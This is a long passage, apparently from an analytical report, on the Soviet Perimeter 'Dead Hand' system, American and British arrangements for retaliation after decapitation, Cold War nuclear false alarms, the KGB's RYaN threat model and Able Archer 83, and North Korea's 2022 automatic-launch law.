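In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system had raised an alarm, the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, which ran the armed forces, would probably have conferred over a secure line. If they had agreed, they would have sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This made a launch possible without ordering one, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders could have chosen not to retaliate, for instance if a single missile looked like an accident.

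Perimeter was designed for a situation in which no leaders were left to decide whether to retaliate. Blair, Hoffman and Podvig describe roughly the same sequence of steps, but they disagree about how much the people involved had to decide.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Activation | In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on; in Blair's account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message that includes part of the code for unlocking the missiles |
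| Sensors | Instruments register the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions |
| Contact check | The system tests whether it can still reach the General Staff |
| Duty crew | Three or four officers in a buried concrete globe outside Moscow check that the system is on, that the lines are dead and that explosions have occurred |
| Command rockets | A buried antenna radios the order to special rockets in silos or on trucks up to 600 miles away |
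| Launch | The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting an order that fires the surviving missiles directly |

Requiring both explosions and a loss of contact makes a false alarm much less likely. An earthquake would shake the ground but produce no radiation, and a broken cable would cut contact but produce neither. But a single stray warhead that landed on the General Staff could satisfy both conditions, and the sensors could not have identified who fired it. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the General Staff on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that the seismic readings had to indicate a massive attack, which would rule out a single explosion.

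Engineers set aside ten missiles for flight tests of the command rocket and stopped after seven launches, according to Missilery.info. In some of these tests, the rocket's broadcast launched real missiles. The best-known exercise took place on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which ordered a command rocket to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka, in the far east. The exercise showed that the chain worked from the radio station to the launch, but it could not show how the system would behave if the General Staff had been killed.

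The rockets bypassed the local launch crews as well as the leadership, so only the team in the bunker could refuse to fire. Suppose any team or crew has a 10% chance of refusing. If every launch crew has to act, about a tenth of the surviving missiles stay in their silos. If one bunker team acts for all of them, there is a 10% chance that no missiles fly and a 90% chance that they all do. The expected number launched is the same, but relying on one team gives the attacker some chance of escaping retaliation altogether, which a fully automatic trigger would have removed.

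### Whether anyone had to decide

Korobushin and Danilevich gave Hines contradictory accounts four days apart in December 1992. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, also contradicted Korobushin when Hines interviewed him nine months later. Most writers who later studied the system have concluded that a person had to approve the launch.

| Source | Account of the automation |
|---|---|
| Korobushin (1992) | Sensors would trigger the command rockets and nobody needed to push a button; the system exists but stays off until a crisis |
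| Danilevich (1992) | The Soviet Union built command rockets, but rejected a fully automatic system because it might start a war by accident |
| Surikov (1993) | His team designed the sensor trigger and two superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it |
| Blair (1993) | A small team carried out mechanical procedures; the rest was automatic |
| Hoffman (2009) | Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, found it too risky and put duty officers in the bunker |
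| Podvig (2025) | Officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the system never operated that way |

Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told them that the automatic system existed. Surikov or Korobushin may have misremembered or misled, or they may have meant different things. Korobushin's remark that nobody needed to push a button is true of the missile crews in every account, since the command rockets triggered the launches for them. The sensors could also have existed but only reported to officers, who then decided whether to launch. But Korobushin also said that the system would work with every command center destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with a system that relied on a crew in a bunker.

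Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in their introduction to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several witnesses described the automatic trigger as deployed, and that at least one later historian agreed. They also note the usual weaknesses of interviews, such as faded and selective memories. Podvig's account deserves more weight because it rests partly on Soviet documents from the period. Surikov's also deserves more weight because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. On balance, the Soviet Union probably designed a fully automatic system and decided against it.

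This would fit other evidence of Soviet attitudes to accidents. The designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Danilevich thought full automation was dangerous, and also unnecessary because better warning and faster missiles gave the leaders time to confer. He preferred a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an attacker could not find, and recalled a belief that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend much the same approach for the United States today.

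The people in the bunker would not necessarily have exercised judgment. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, quotes the book's description of "relatively junior duty officers" with no link to the outside world. They could not ask Washington for an explanation or recall the rockets after launch. They would have learned of the explosions from the same sensors that an automatic trigger would have used, so they could have caught a technical fault only if the readings or the situation seemed odd to them. Podvig expects that someone would still have assessed the whole situation before ordering a launch, but says it is unknown how much freedom the crew had. On the ladder set out earlier, Perimeter was a form of predelegation in which machines did nearly everything except make the launch decision.

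### A deterrent that nobody announced

The theory of commitment implies that a state should tell its rivals about a machine built to guarantee retaliation, as Dr. Strangelove pointed out. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret until the country collapsed.

American intelligence tracked both missiles in the November 1984 exercise, but the exercise looked like an ordinary test. Some American officials later understood more, since they corroborated key details for Blair before he published his article on 8 October 1993. Korobushin had told a Pentagon contractor about the system ten months earlier. Yarynich, another of Blair's informants, took a personal risk by talking. Cornwell (1993) reported in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* that the Pentagon had no comment on the article and that the other specialists consulted by the *New York Times* thought the story unlikely but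 possible.

The news spread slowly even after that. Yarynich published a book on nuclear command in 2003, and Dill announced in *C3* (2015) that her team had borrowed Blair's copy and put a scan of it online. A journalist described the system to James Woolsey, who had been director of the CIA when Blair's article came out, and Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" (ABC News, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009). He may have been discreet or have forgotten, but his reply suggests that the CIA had not based its view of Russia on the system.

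Perimeter could neither deter Washington nor frighten it into striking first, because Washington hadn't heard of it. The absence of an American attack between 1985 and 1991 is therefore not evidence that Perimeter worked or that such machines are safe. The secrecy was also dangerous, because American planners who expected a strike on Moscow to prevent retaliation would have underestimated *k*, the loss they would suffer if they struck first. Hoffman thinks this made Perimeter riskier than an announced system.

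Publication in 1993 might have provided a better test, but by then the Cold War was over and neither government was seriously considering an attack. Neither Blair nor Hoffman reports an American war plan, alert or negotiating position that changed because of Perimeter. Yarynich hoped that both countries would share the secrets of their command systems, which he thought would let them deter each other with far fewer warheads. West Hawaii Today records that governments were not interested. (By 2025 a former Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, was invoking the Dead Hand in public.)

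The Soviet Union's reasons for keeping the system secret are still unclear. Yarynich, who knew the system from the inside, called the secrecy "utter stupidity". Hoffman guessed that Soviet leaders felt insecure and feared the United States would target the system if it knew where to look, though he told Daily Kos that he had no proof. His guess is reasonable because a bunker, an antenna and a few rockets are much easier to attack than a whole missile force.

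But Soviet leaders did consider publicity. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss switching on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, though it is unclear from the documents whether they objected to the notification, the automation or both. Lowther and McGiffin later proposed almost exactly the same arrangement for the United States.

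Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that Soviet officials, from the defense minister down, had repeatedly threatened full nuclear retaliation for a single American weapon. He said this was propaganda, and that in a real war the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. While making this threat publicly, the Soviet Union concealed the machine that could have made an automatic response more likely.

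Podvig suspects that the United States might have been skeptical if the Soviet Union had explained its command procedures, as it was when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Savranskaya would like someone to ask former Soviet officials whether they had considered how their posture looked to Washington, a question they credit to Daniel Ellsberg.

### Taking pressure off Soviet leaders

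Perimeter may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on a warning, a purpose that didn't depend on what Americans thought of the system. In Hoffman's account, a leader who received a warning could switch Perimeter on and leave the decision to the officers in the bunker, instead of choosing within six to ten minutes whether to launch. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and there would be no launch. If it was real, the officers could still retaliate.

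Suppose a leader, unlike the victim in the two-move game, badly wants to avoid being attacked without retaliating. The leader puts the loss at 200 if that happens, at 100 if the country suffers an attack and retaliates, and also at 100 for launching on warning, since a mistaken launch would bring a real attack in reply. Waiting through a false alarm costs 0. Without Perimeter, the leader expects an attack to have an 80% chance of preventing retaliation, so waiting through a real one costs 180 on average. With *p* as the chance that the alarm is real, the leader does better by launching if

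180*p* > 100

which means if *p* is above about 56%. Now suppose Perimeter cuts the chance of failing to retaliate to 5%. Waiting through a real attack then costs 105, and *p* has to be above 95% before launching on warning is the better choice.

The crisis alarm in the earlier example was 91% likely to be real. A leader without Perimeter would launch on it, and one with Perimeter would wait. About one in eleven such alarms would be false, and waiting would then prevent a nuclear war. This calculation does not depend on the adversary's beliefs, so a secret machine can be worth building, provided that its owner's leaders trust it.

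Podvig's description of the whole Soviet system supports this explanation. The preliminary command, the wait for explosions and the reserve command post let leaders delay an irreversible decision. Falcone and colleagues have made a similar "decide under attack" proposal for the United States, except that the president would give an order and could then cancel it.

Other Soviet testimony points to plans for launching before American warheads landed rather than after. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that he mainly wanted a system that could launch as soon as sensors detected American missiles. He expected radar to confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so he thought there was enough time to fire even if the leaders deliberated for more than ten minutes. Surikov went further and claimed that the basic Soviet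 plan was to strike first, because the people who knew the systems best did not believe the systems could survive an attack and respond.

If Podvig is right, the leaders already intended to wait rather than launch on warning, so there was little pressure for Perimeter to relieve, although only a system of this kind made waiting reasonable. If Korobushin is right, the leaders had time to respond to missiles from the United States but not to Pershings from West Germany, and Perimeter would have helped mainly with the Pershings. Surikov's claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, and Danilevich denied that the General Staff ever seriously considered a first strike.

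The people who described the system also had reasons to present it favorably. An officer who spent years on a machine for destroying the United States might prefer to remember it as a safeguard against haste. Perimeter could have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders even if nobody built it for that purpose, but there is no record of a Soviet leader switching it on during an alarm. It was not yet in service in September 1983, when a satellite system falsely reported American launches.

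### American and British arrangements

The United States had built command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile so that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could reach its forces after an attack had destroyed its other links. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union had built "the same type of system". His interviewer pointed out that a person had to push a button to launch the American rocket, and Danilevich agreed that the transmission was the automatic part. The American system had no equivalent of Perimeter's bunker, with its sensors and standing permission to fire. It could transmit an order after an attack, but it did not determine who would give the order if the president was dead.

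American presidents dealt with that problem through predelegation, giving military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation. Blair regarded this as America's counterpart to Perimeter, though it relied less on technology. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. They could act on that authority because the military held all the codes needed for a full attack, contrary to the common belief that only the president could supply them. Blair presumed in 1993 that the arrangements still applied, and wanted the president to revoke them.

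Predelegation also creates the conflict between "always" and "never", but without a machine. It spreads authority among more people than Perimeter did, which makes it harder for an attacker to kill everyone who could retaliate but gives more people the chance to misjudge. Suppose five commanders have the authority, and each independently has a 70% chance of being killed or cut off and a 1% chance of wrongly concluding during a crisis that the conditions have been met. The chance that none of them can act is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that at least one misjudges is nearly 5%.

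Britain uses a third method, in which a new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options are usually said to be retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, or placing the submarine under an ally's command. The commander would open the letter only after concluding that no British authority was left.

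The letters make it clearer who decides than the other arrangements do. The prime minister decides months or years in advance, without time pressure, unless the letter leaves the decision to the commander. But a decision made that early cannot take account of who attacked, why, or with how many weapons. With Winnefeld's delayed order, the president would at least decide after hearing the warning.

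| Arrangement | Who decides if the leaders are dead | What the owner disclosed | What the adversary was apparently meant to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Duty officers, with an uncertain amount of discretion | Nothing | That any nuclear attack would bring full retaliation |
| American command rockets | Nobody new; the rockets only carry orders | Little about how they would be used | That an attack could not cut off American forces |
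| American predelegation | Senior commanders | Nothing official at the time | That the president controlled the weapons |
| British letters | The prime minister in advance, or a submarine commander | That the letters exist, but not their contents | That destroying London might not prevent retaliation |

The last column is partly guesswork, because governments seldom write down what they want a rival to think. The United States predelegated launch authority while saying publicly that only the president could order a launch. That message worked against deterrence, because a rival that believed it had more reason to hope that killing the president would prevent a launch. Washington may have cared more about reassuring its own citizens and allies that no general could start a nuclear war. Both superpowers hid the arrangements that would have made a decapitation attack look pointless, so Soviet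 secrecy about Perimeter is less unusual than the comparison with *Dr. Strangelove* suggests.

Britain came closest to what the theory recommends by publicizing the arrangement while keeping the prime minister's instruction secret. An attacker has to guess whether the prime minister wrote "retaliate" and whether the commander would obey. If it estimates the first at 60% and the second at 80%, it would put the chance of retaliation at 48%. That is far above the 9% needed to deter an attack in peacetime in the earlier example, but below the 55% needed in a grave crisis. An automatic launch or a published letter would make retaliation more certain, but no prime minister has chosen either.

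All of these governments wanted to be able to retaliate after losing their leaders, and in each case a person probably still had to make the decision. The Soviet design that Akhromeev rejected seems to have come closest to removing that person. These cases offer little evidence of how a rival would respond to such a machine, because Washington did not know about Perimeter while it might have mattered, and nobody tried to wipe out the leadership of any of these states.

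There is a little testimony about how Soviet officers saw America's flying command posts. When Hines asked why Soviet officers had feared an attack in the early 1980s, Korobushin listed new American missiles, multiple warheads and the flying command posts, which he said could activate launch commands with a recording of the president's voice. The United States could have regarded these aircraft as a way to retaliate after losing its command centers on the ground, but Korobushin counted them as signs that it was preparing to strike first. He recalled that the Soviet Union developed something "similar but better". He was speaking years later, and the aircraft were only one item on his list. But his memory of being afraid is relevant because he had run the control systems on the Soviet side, and so was one of the people whom an American effort to make retaliation certain should have reassured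 or deterred.

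## False alarms and computer estimates of enemy intentions

Several times during the Cold War, warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, and the people on duty had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the reports. The Soviet Union also used a computer to estimate how vulnerable it was to an American first strike. Its estimates were much harder to check than the attack warnings.

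| Alarm | Cause | What the machines showed | Why people doubted it | Duration | How far up it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Test software leaked into the live display | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Satellites and radars saw nothing; relations were fairly calm | 6–8 minutes | Probably the national security adviser |
| United States, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Satellites and radars saw nothing | Minutes | The president, afterwards |
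| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on high clouds | 1 missile, then 4 more | Too few missiles; a new and doubtful satellite system | Minutes | The General Staff |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | 1 rocket resembling a submarine-launched missile | Its path led away from Russia | Less than the rocket's 24-minute flight | The president |

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

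The 1979 warning appeared simultaneously at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's war room. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure, so a rule about handling tapes would not have been enough to prevent another failure.

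The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

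The National Security Archive places this call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, because NORAD's computers routinely sent out messages reporting "000" missiles, and on 3 June one of them began replacing some of the zeros with twos. But the first figure, 250, doesn't fit that fault, so the date remains uncertain.

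Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD then kept its computers running for three days to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Some crews started their engines again, but the president's command aircraft did not move, according to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make it fail again. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities at over $16 million.

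In 1960 a radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for missiles. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers held an emergency conference in March 1980 because the possible path of a Soviet missile launched from the Kurile Islands included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that a separate false report of a submarine launch off Oregon left Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

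Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but thought that "human safeguards" would stop anyone from doing something irreversible. Sagan was less confident, because the officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

### A protest from Moscow

Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, he was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had informed top American leaders. If Brzezinski was called on the night of the alarm, those reports were wrong. Officials had apparently kept the call secret to avoid frightening the public, so it looked to Moscow as if computers and duty officers had handled the warning on their own.

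This is a rare record of how one nuclear power reacted when its rival's leaders seemed uninvolved in a warning decision. Brezhnev said he was extremely anxious. He may also have enjoyed the chance to embarrass Washington, which replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet Union had similar safeguards.

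### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow in September 1983 when a satellite system called Oko reported the launch of five American missiles. He had learned to expect a first strike of hundreds, so an attack with five made little sense to him. He also distrusted the system, which had been in service for only about a year.

Petrov also mentioned that ground radar had detected nothing, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. Ordinary Soviet radars could detect American land-based missiles only about 13 minutes before impact, whereas the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning. For roughly the first 17 minutes, the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack. Petrov based his decision mainly on what he thought an attack would look like.

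Accounts differ over whether Petrov told his superiors about the warning once he had concluded it was false. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), says that Petrov immediately judged the alarm false and that the General Staff accepted this straightaway.

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedures, a confirmed alarm would have led to a preliminary command and then a wait for explosions that would never have come. That wait would still have been dangerous, because the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, suffered kidney failure that same month, and American sensors might have detected Soviet forces preparing to launch.

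### A rocket to study the northern lights

In 1995, a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights alarmed Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew, and the rocket looked to them like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single warhead exploding high over Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

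Relations between Russia and the West were far better in 1995 than in 1983, yet the 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command. The Russian warning system alerted the president to a single rocket, although Petrov had thought in 1983 that five missiles were too few to be an attack. The general level of tension therefore doesn't explain how seriously people took an alarm. Their ideas of how an attack would begin may have mattered more. Yeltsin may also have exaggerated the danger, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want a distraction.

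### A computer that scored the balance of power

While Oko was used to detect missiles, Soviet intelligence officers looked for signs of a decision to fire them. Their programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) records that in 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy".

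*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review of the period by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the source of most public information about the KGB's computer model. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

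The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to it. At 70 the Soviet Union had a comfortable margin, and at 60 it was still safe from a first strike. By 1984 its score was 45. Below 40 it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

One passage of the declassified report refers to a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the words before it, so the passage could describe a plan, a prediction or one informant's opinion. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was linked to any war plan. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the model's results every month, but the Board could not tell how much the model influenced the committee. The Board suspected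 that Soviet leaders found the model persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

The model measured strength, and its users inferred intentions from the result. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was decisively stronger, so the score could indicate growing danger even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. If American power grew by 4% a year and Soviet power by 2%, a score of 45 would fall below 40 in about six years.

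### Blood drives and parking lots

RYaN also relied on officers abroad to look for signs of preparation. The KGB received funding for 300 new posts for this work, according to East German intelligence notes described by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog. The officers were to watch for unusually full government parking lots, large blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, money moving to banks in neutral countries, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. Miles found that the final list, completed in 1986, had 292 indicators.

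From February 1983 the KGB's offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had found anything. The Advisory Board reports that none of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own office was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

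The office kept sending them. In March 1984 it cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the office passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow singled out the report for praise. According to the Nuclear Museum, the KGB officer Yuri Shvets later recalled having to "count cars and cut facts out of whole cloth" in Washington.

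Even honest reporting would have looked alarming. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in any two weeks for some innocent reason, about 15 would appear every two weeks in peacetime. To learn anything from the count, headquarters would have needed to know that 15 was normal and watch for a rise to 30 or 40. But the London reports were selective, lacked context and didn't name their sources, so an analyst in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a stolen document. Several offices might also have sent the same story, making one rumor look like several confirmations.

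Some of the military data was also wrong. Warsaw Pact sources put the Pershing II's range at 2,500 km, enough to hit Moscow from West Germany. Its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from there.

### Able Archer 83

In February 1983, KGB headquarters issued instructions that described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably part of the immediate preparations for an attack. It expected the attack to come 7 to 10 days after a preliminary decision to launch it. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced consulting about nuclear weapons and ordering their use. The exercise therefore simulated one of the main warning signs the KGB was looking for.

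That year's version had new procedures for releasing the weapons and a script in which imaginary forces moved through rising alert levels. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Advisory Board describes a Soviet reaction previously seen only in real crises. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep more aircraft ready. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought the decision was right but noted that officers had made it on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean.

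### How close 1983 came to war

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the Advisory Board rejected that conclusion and wrote that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger". Miles, a historian who used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, thinks the 1984 conclusion was correct.

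| Evidence | The Advisory Board's interpretation | Miles's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at Soviet air bases | Some forces were preparing to strike first or hit back | A normal response to a series of large NATO exercises |
| End of the alert | Over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise | Over on 9 November, just as the nuclear phase began |
| RYaN | A working computer model that influenced leaders' fears | A research project whose indicators were still in dispute |
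| Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain | Part of a body of reports showing genuine fear | The source of most of the story, and possibly mistaken about a telegram |

Miles has strong evidence about Able Archer itself. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened in on the channels NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike, and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt with domestic business. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN were still to be made.

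But the KGB's archives remain closed, and East European allies may not have known what a few people in Moscow were thinking. Former Soviet officials also had reason to deny that they had panicked. The meeting on 15 November is weak evidence, because the exercise had already ended harmlessly by then. Miles adds that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his sickbed. This is more relevant, though it depends on their memories.

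The Advisory Board was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge" and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

The disagreement about the computer may arise partly because the sources describe different systems. The Board describes a model that scored the two countries' overall strength, while the East German documents mainly concern a system for analyzing signs of an attack. The first could have been running in 1983 while the second was unfinished. In that case, Soviet leaders had a computer-generated score that showed their country growing weaker, but no computer system to warn them of an imminent attack.

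There is good evidence of a general Soviet fear that the United States was becoming strong enough to attack. A CIA study (1997) also concluded that the Soviet alarm was more genuine than staged, which fits Kataev's memory of a department that kept someone on duty every night. The evidence that leaders expected an attack during Able Archer is much weaker, and there is almost none that they considered striking first. In July 1981, soon after launching RYaN, Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He seems to have been taking precautions, although he may have become more fearful over the next two years.

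### Reading the same evidence differently

The London office and its superiors in Moscow offer the best comparison of how beliefs affect the interpretation of a warning. They had much of the same information, but the officers in London saw ordinary life continuing around them, while headquarters had already decided that the West was preparing for war. Bayes' rule would predict that they would interpret warnings differently, since the same alarm leaves someone who already expected an attack more convinced that one is coming than someone who did not.

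American analysts also had strong beliefs. They knew the United States was not planning to attack, and treated Soviet fears as propaganda. The Board criticized them for assuming that adversaries think like Americans, and recommended weighing the harm each possible mistake could do. Suppose the fear had an 80% chance of being staged. If ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm and accommodating a staged one would do 5, the expected harm is 20 from ignoring it and 4 from accommodating it. So even if the analysts were right that the fear was probably staged, they could have been wrong to dismiss it.

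In the American alarms, though, sensors provided most of the evidence that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension made people skeptical from the start in 1979, but if Gates is right, Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation until he heard that other systems had detected nothing.

The evidence about beliefs can also be circular. Miles argues that the General Staff's quick dismissal of Petrov's alarm shows that Soviet officers did not really expect an attack. If the dismissal is used as evidence of low expectations, it can't also be used to show that those expectations caused it. Even a frightened officer might have doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

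### Alarms that nobody survived to describe

Historians can study only the alarms that did not end in nuclear war. If each of the five alarms in the table had a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of avoiding war all five times would be 59%, compared with 95% if each had a 1% chance. Surviving all five therefore does little to show whether a system is fairly safe or very dangerous. The record is even less informative than these figures suggest, because an all-out war might leave nobody to study it.

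None of these warnings was real, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time. Petrov was right, but nobody knows whether the same reasoning would have led him to ignore a small attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership.

### What an automated system would have done

An automated launch system connected to NORAD's display would have received convincing but false data showing an attack in 1979, and again in June 1980 if it accepted the displayed numbers without checking them. A system connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no attack either time. One that relied on Oko alone would have launched in September 1983 unless its programmers had set it to ignore small attacks. A system like Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, would not have launched in any of these cases.

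The American failures needed only fairly simple repairs. In 1981 the GAO expected that separating test data better and adding error checks to messages would prevent a repeat. Machine learning might help more with failures like Oko's. Agahi suggests that it could spot unusual patterns in sensor readings and alert operators to a faulty sensor. But it would work best on faults similar to those in its training data, and in 1983 Oko was too new to have much of a record. In the Norwegian case, the rocket was real and the sensors were working, so a shared database of launch notices would have been more useful than better software.

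Agahi also worries that AI may recognize a launch without understanding the political and military context. RYaN's users had plenty of context, but much of it was wrong. Modern software could have removed many of the false signs by searching every British newspaper to work out how many blood drives were normal. It would not have corrected the assumption that a much stronger United States would be tempted to attack. A better computer could have calculated the Soviet score more accurately, but the score still would not have been evidence of what the United States intended to do.

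## What nuclear states have threatened and promised since 2018

In 1983 American intelligence had to guess what Soviet leaders feared and how they planned to retaliate. Governments have since become more open on the subject. North Korea has written automatic launch into law, and a former Russian president has taunted an American president with the Dead Hand. Most nuclear-armed states have also promised to keep people in control. Rivals have publicly reacted to some of these statements, but usually to several other things at the same time.

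### North Korea's automatic clause

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack endangers this command, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" against the attackers and their leadership, following a plan decided in advance. In September 2023 the parliament added the nuclear build-up to the constitution without changing the automatic clause.

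The clause does not specify whether a machine or a person would launch the strike. "Automatically" could mean sensors wired to missiles, or it could mean predelegation, in which officers have standing orders to fire without asking again. Standing orders are easier to arrange because they require no new technology. The conditions for a strike are also broad, since the command only has to be in danger and the attack need not be nuclear.

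South Korea's military plans gave the North a reason to want such a clause. Under its "Kill Chain" strategy, the South would destroy North Korean missiles that seemed about to launch. Under a companion plan, it would target the North's leaders in retaliation for an attack. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in May 2022, had promised to strengthen both.

These plans did not become less prominent after the law passed, which suggests that it did not deter Seoul. Within a week, the South Korean defense ministry warned that using nuclear weapons would put the North on a "path of self-destruction". In April 2023, Yoon and President Biden set up a joint group to consult on nuclear planning. An American ballistic missile submarine visited Busan that July, the first such visit in about four decades. In 2024, South Korea created a new command to run its strike weapons.

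This doesn't prove that the law backfired, because North Korea tested a record number of missiles in 2022 and Yoon had campaigned on a tougher policy before the law existed. The absence of an attack on Kim doesn't show that the law worked either. There is no sign that anyone was about to attack, and the North could already have responded with artillery or nuclear weapons.

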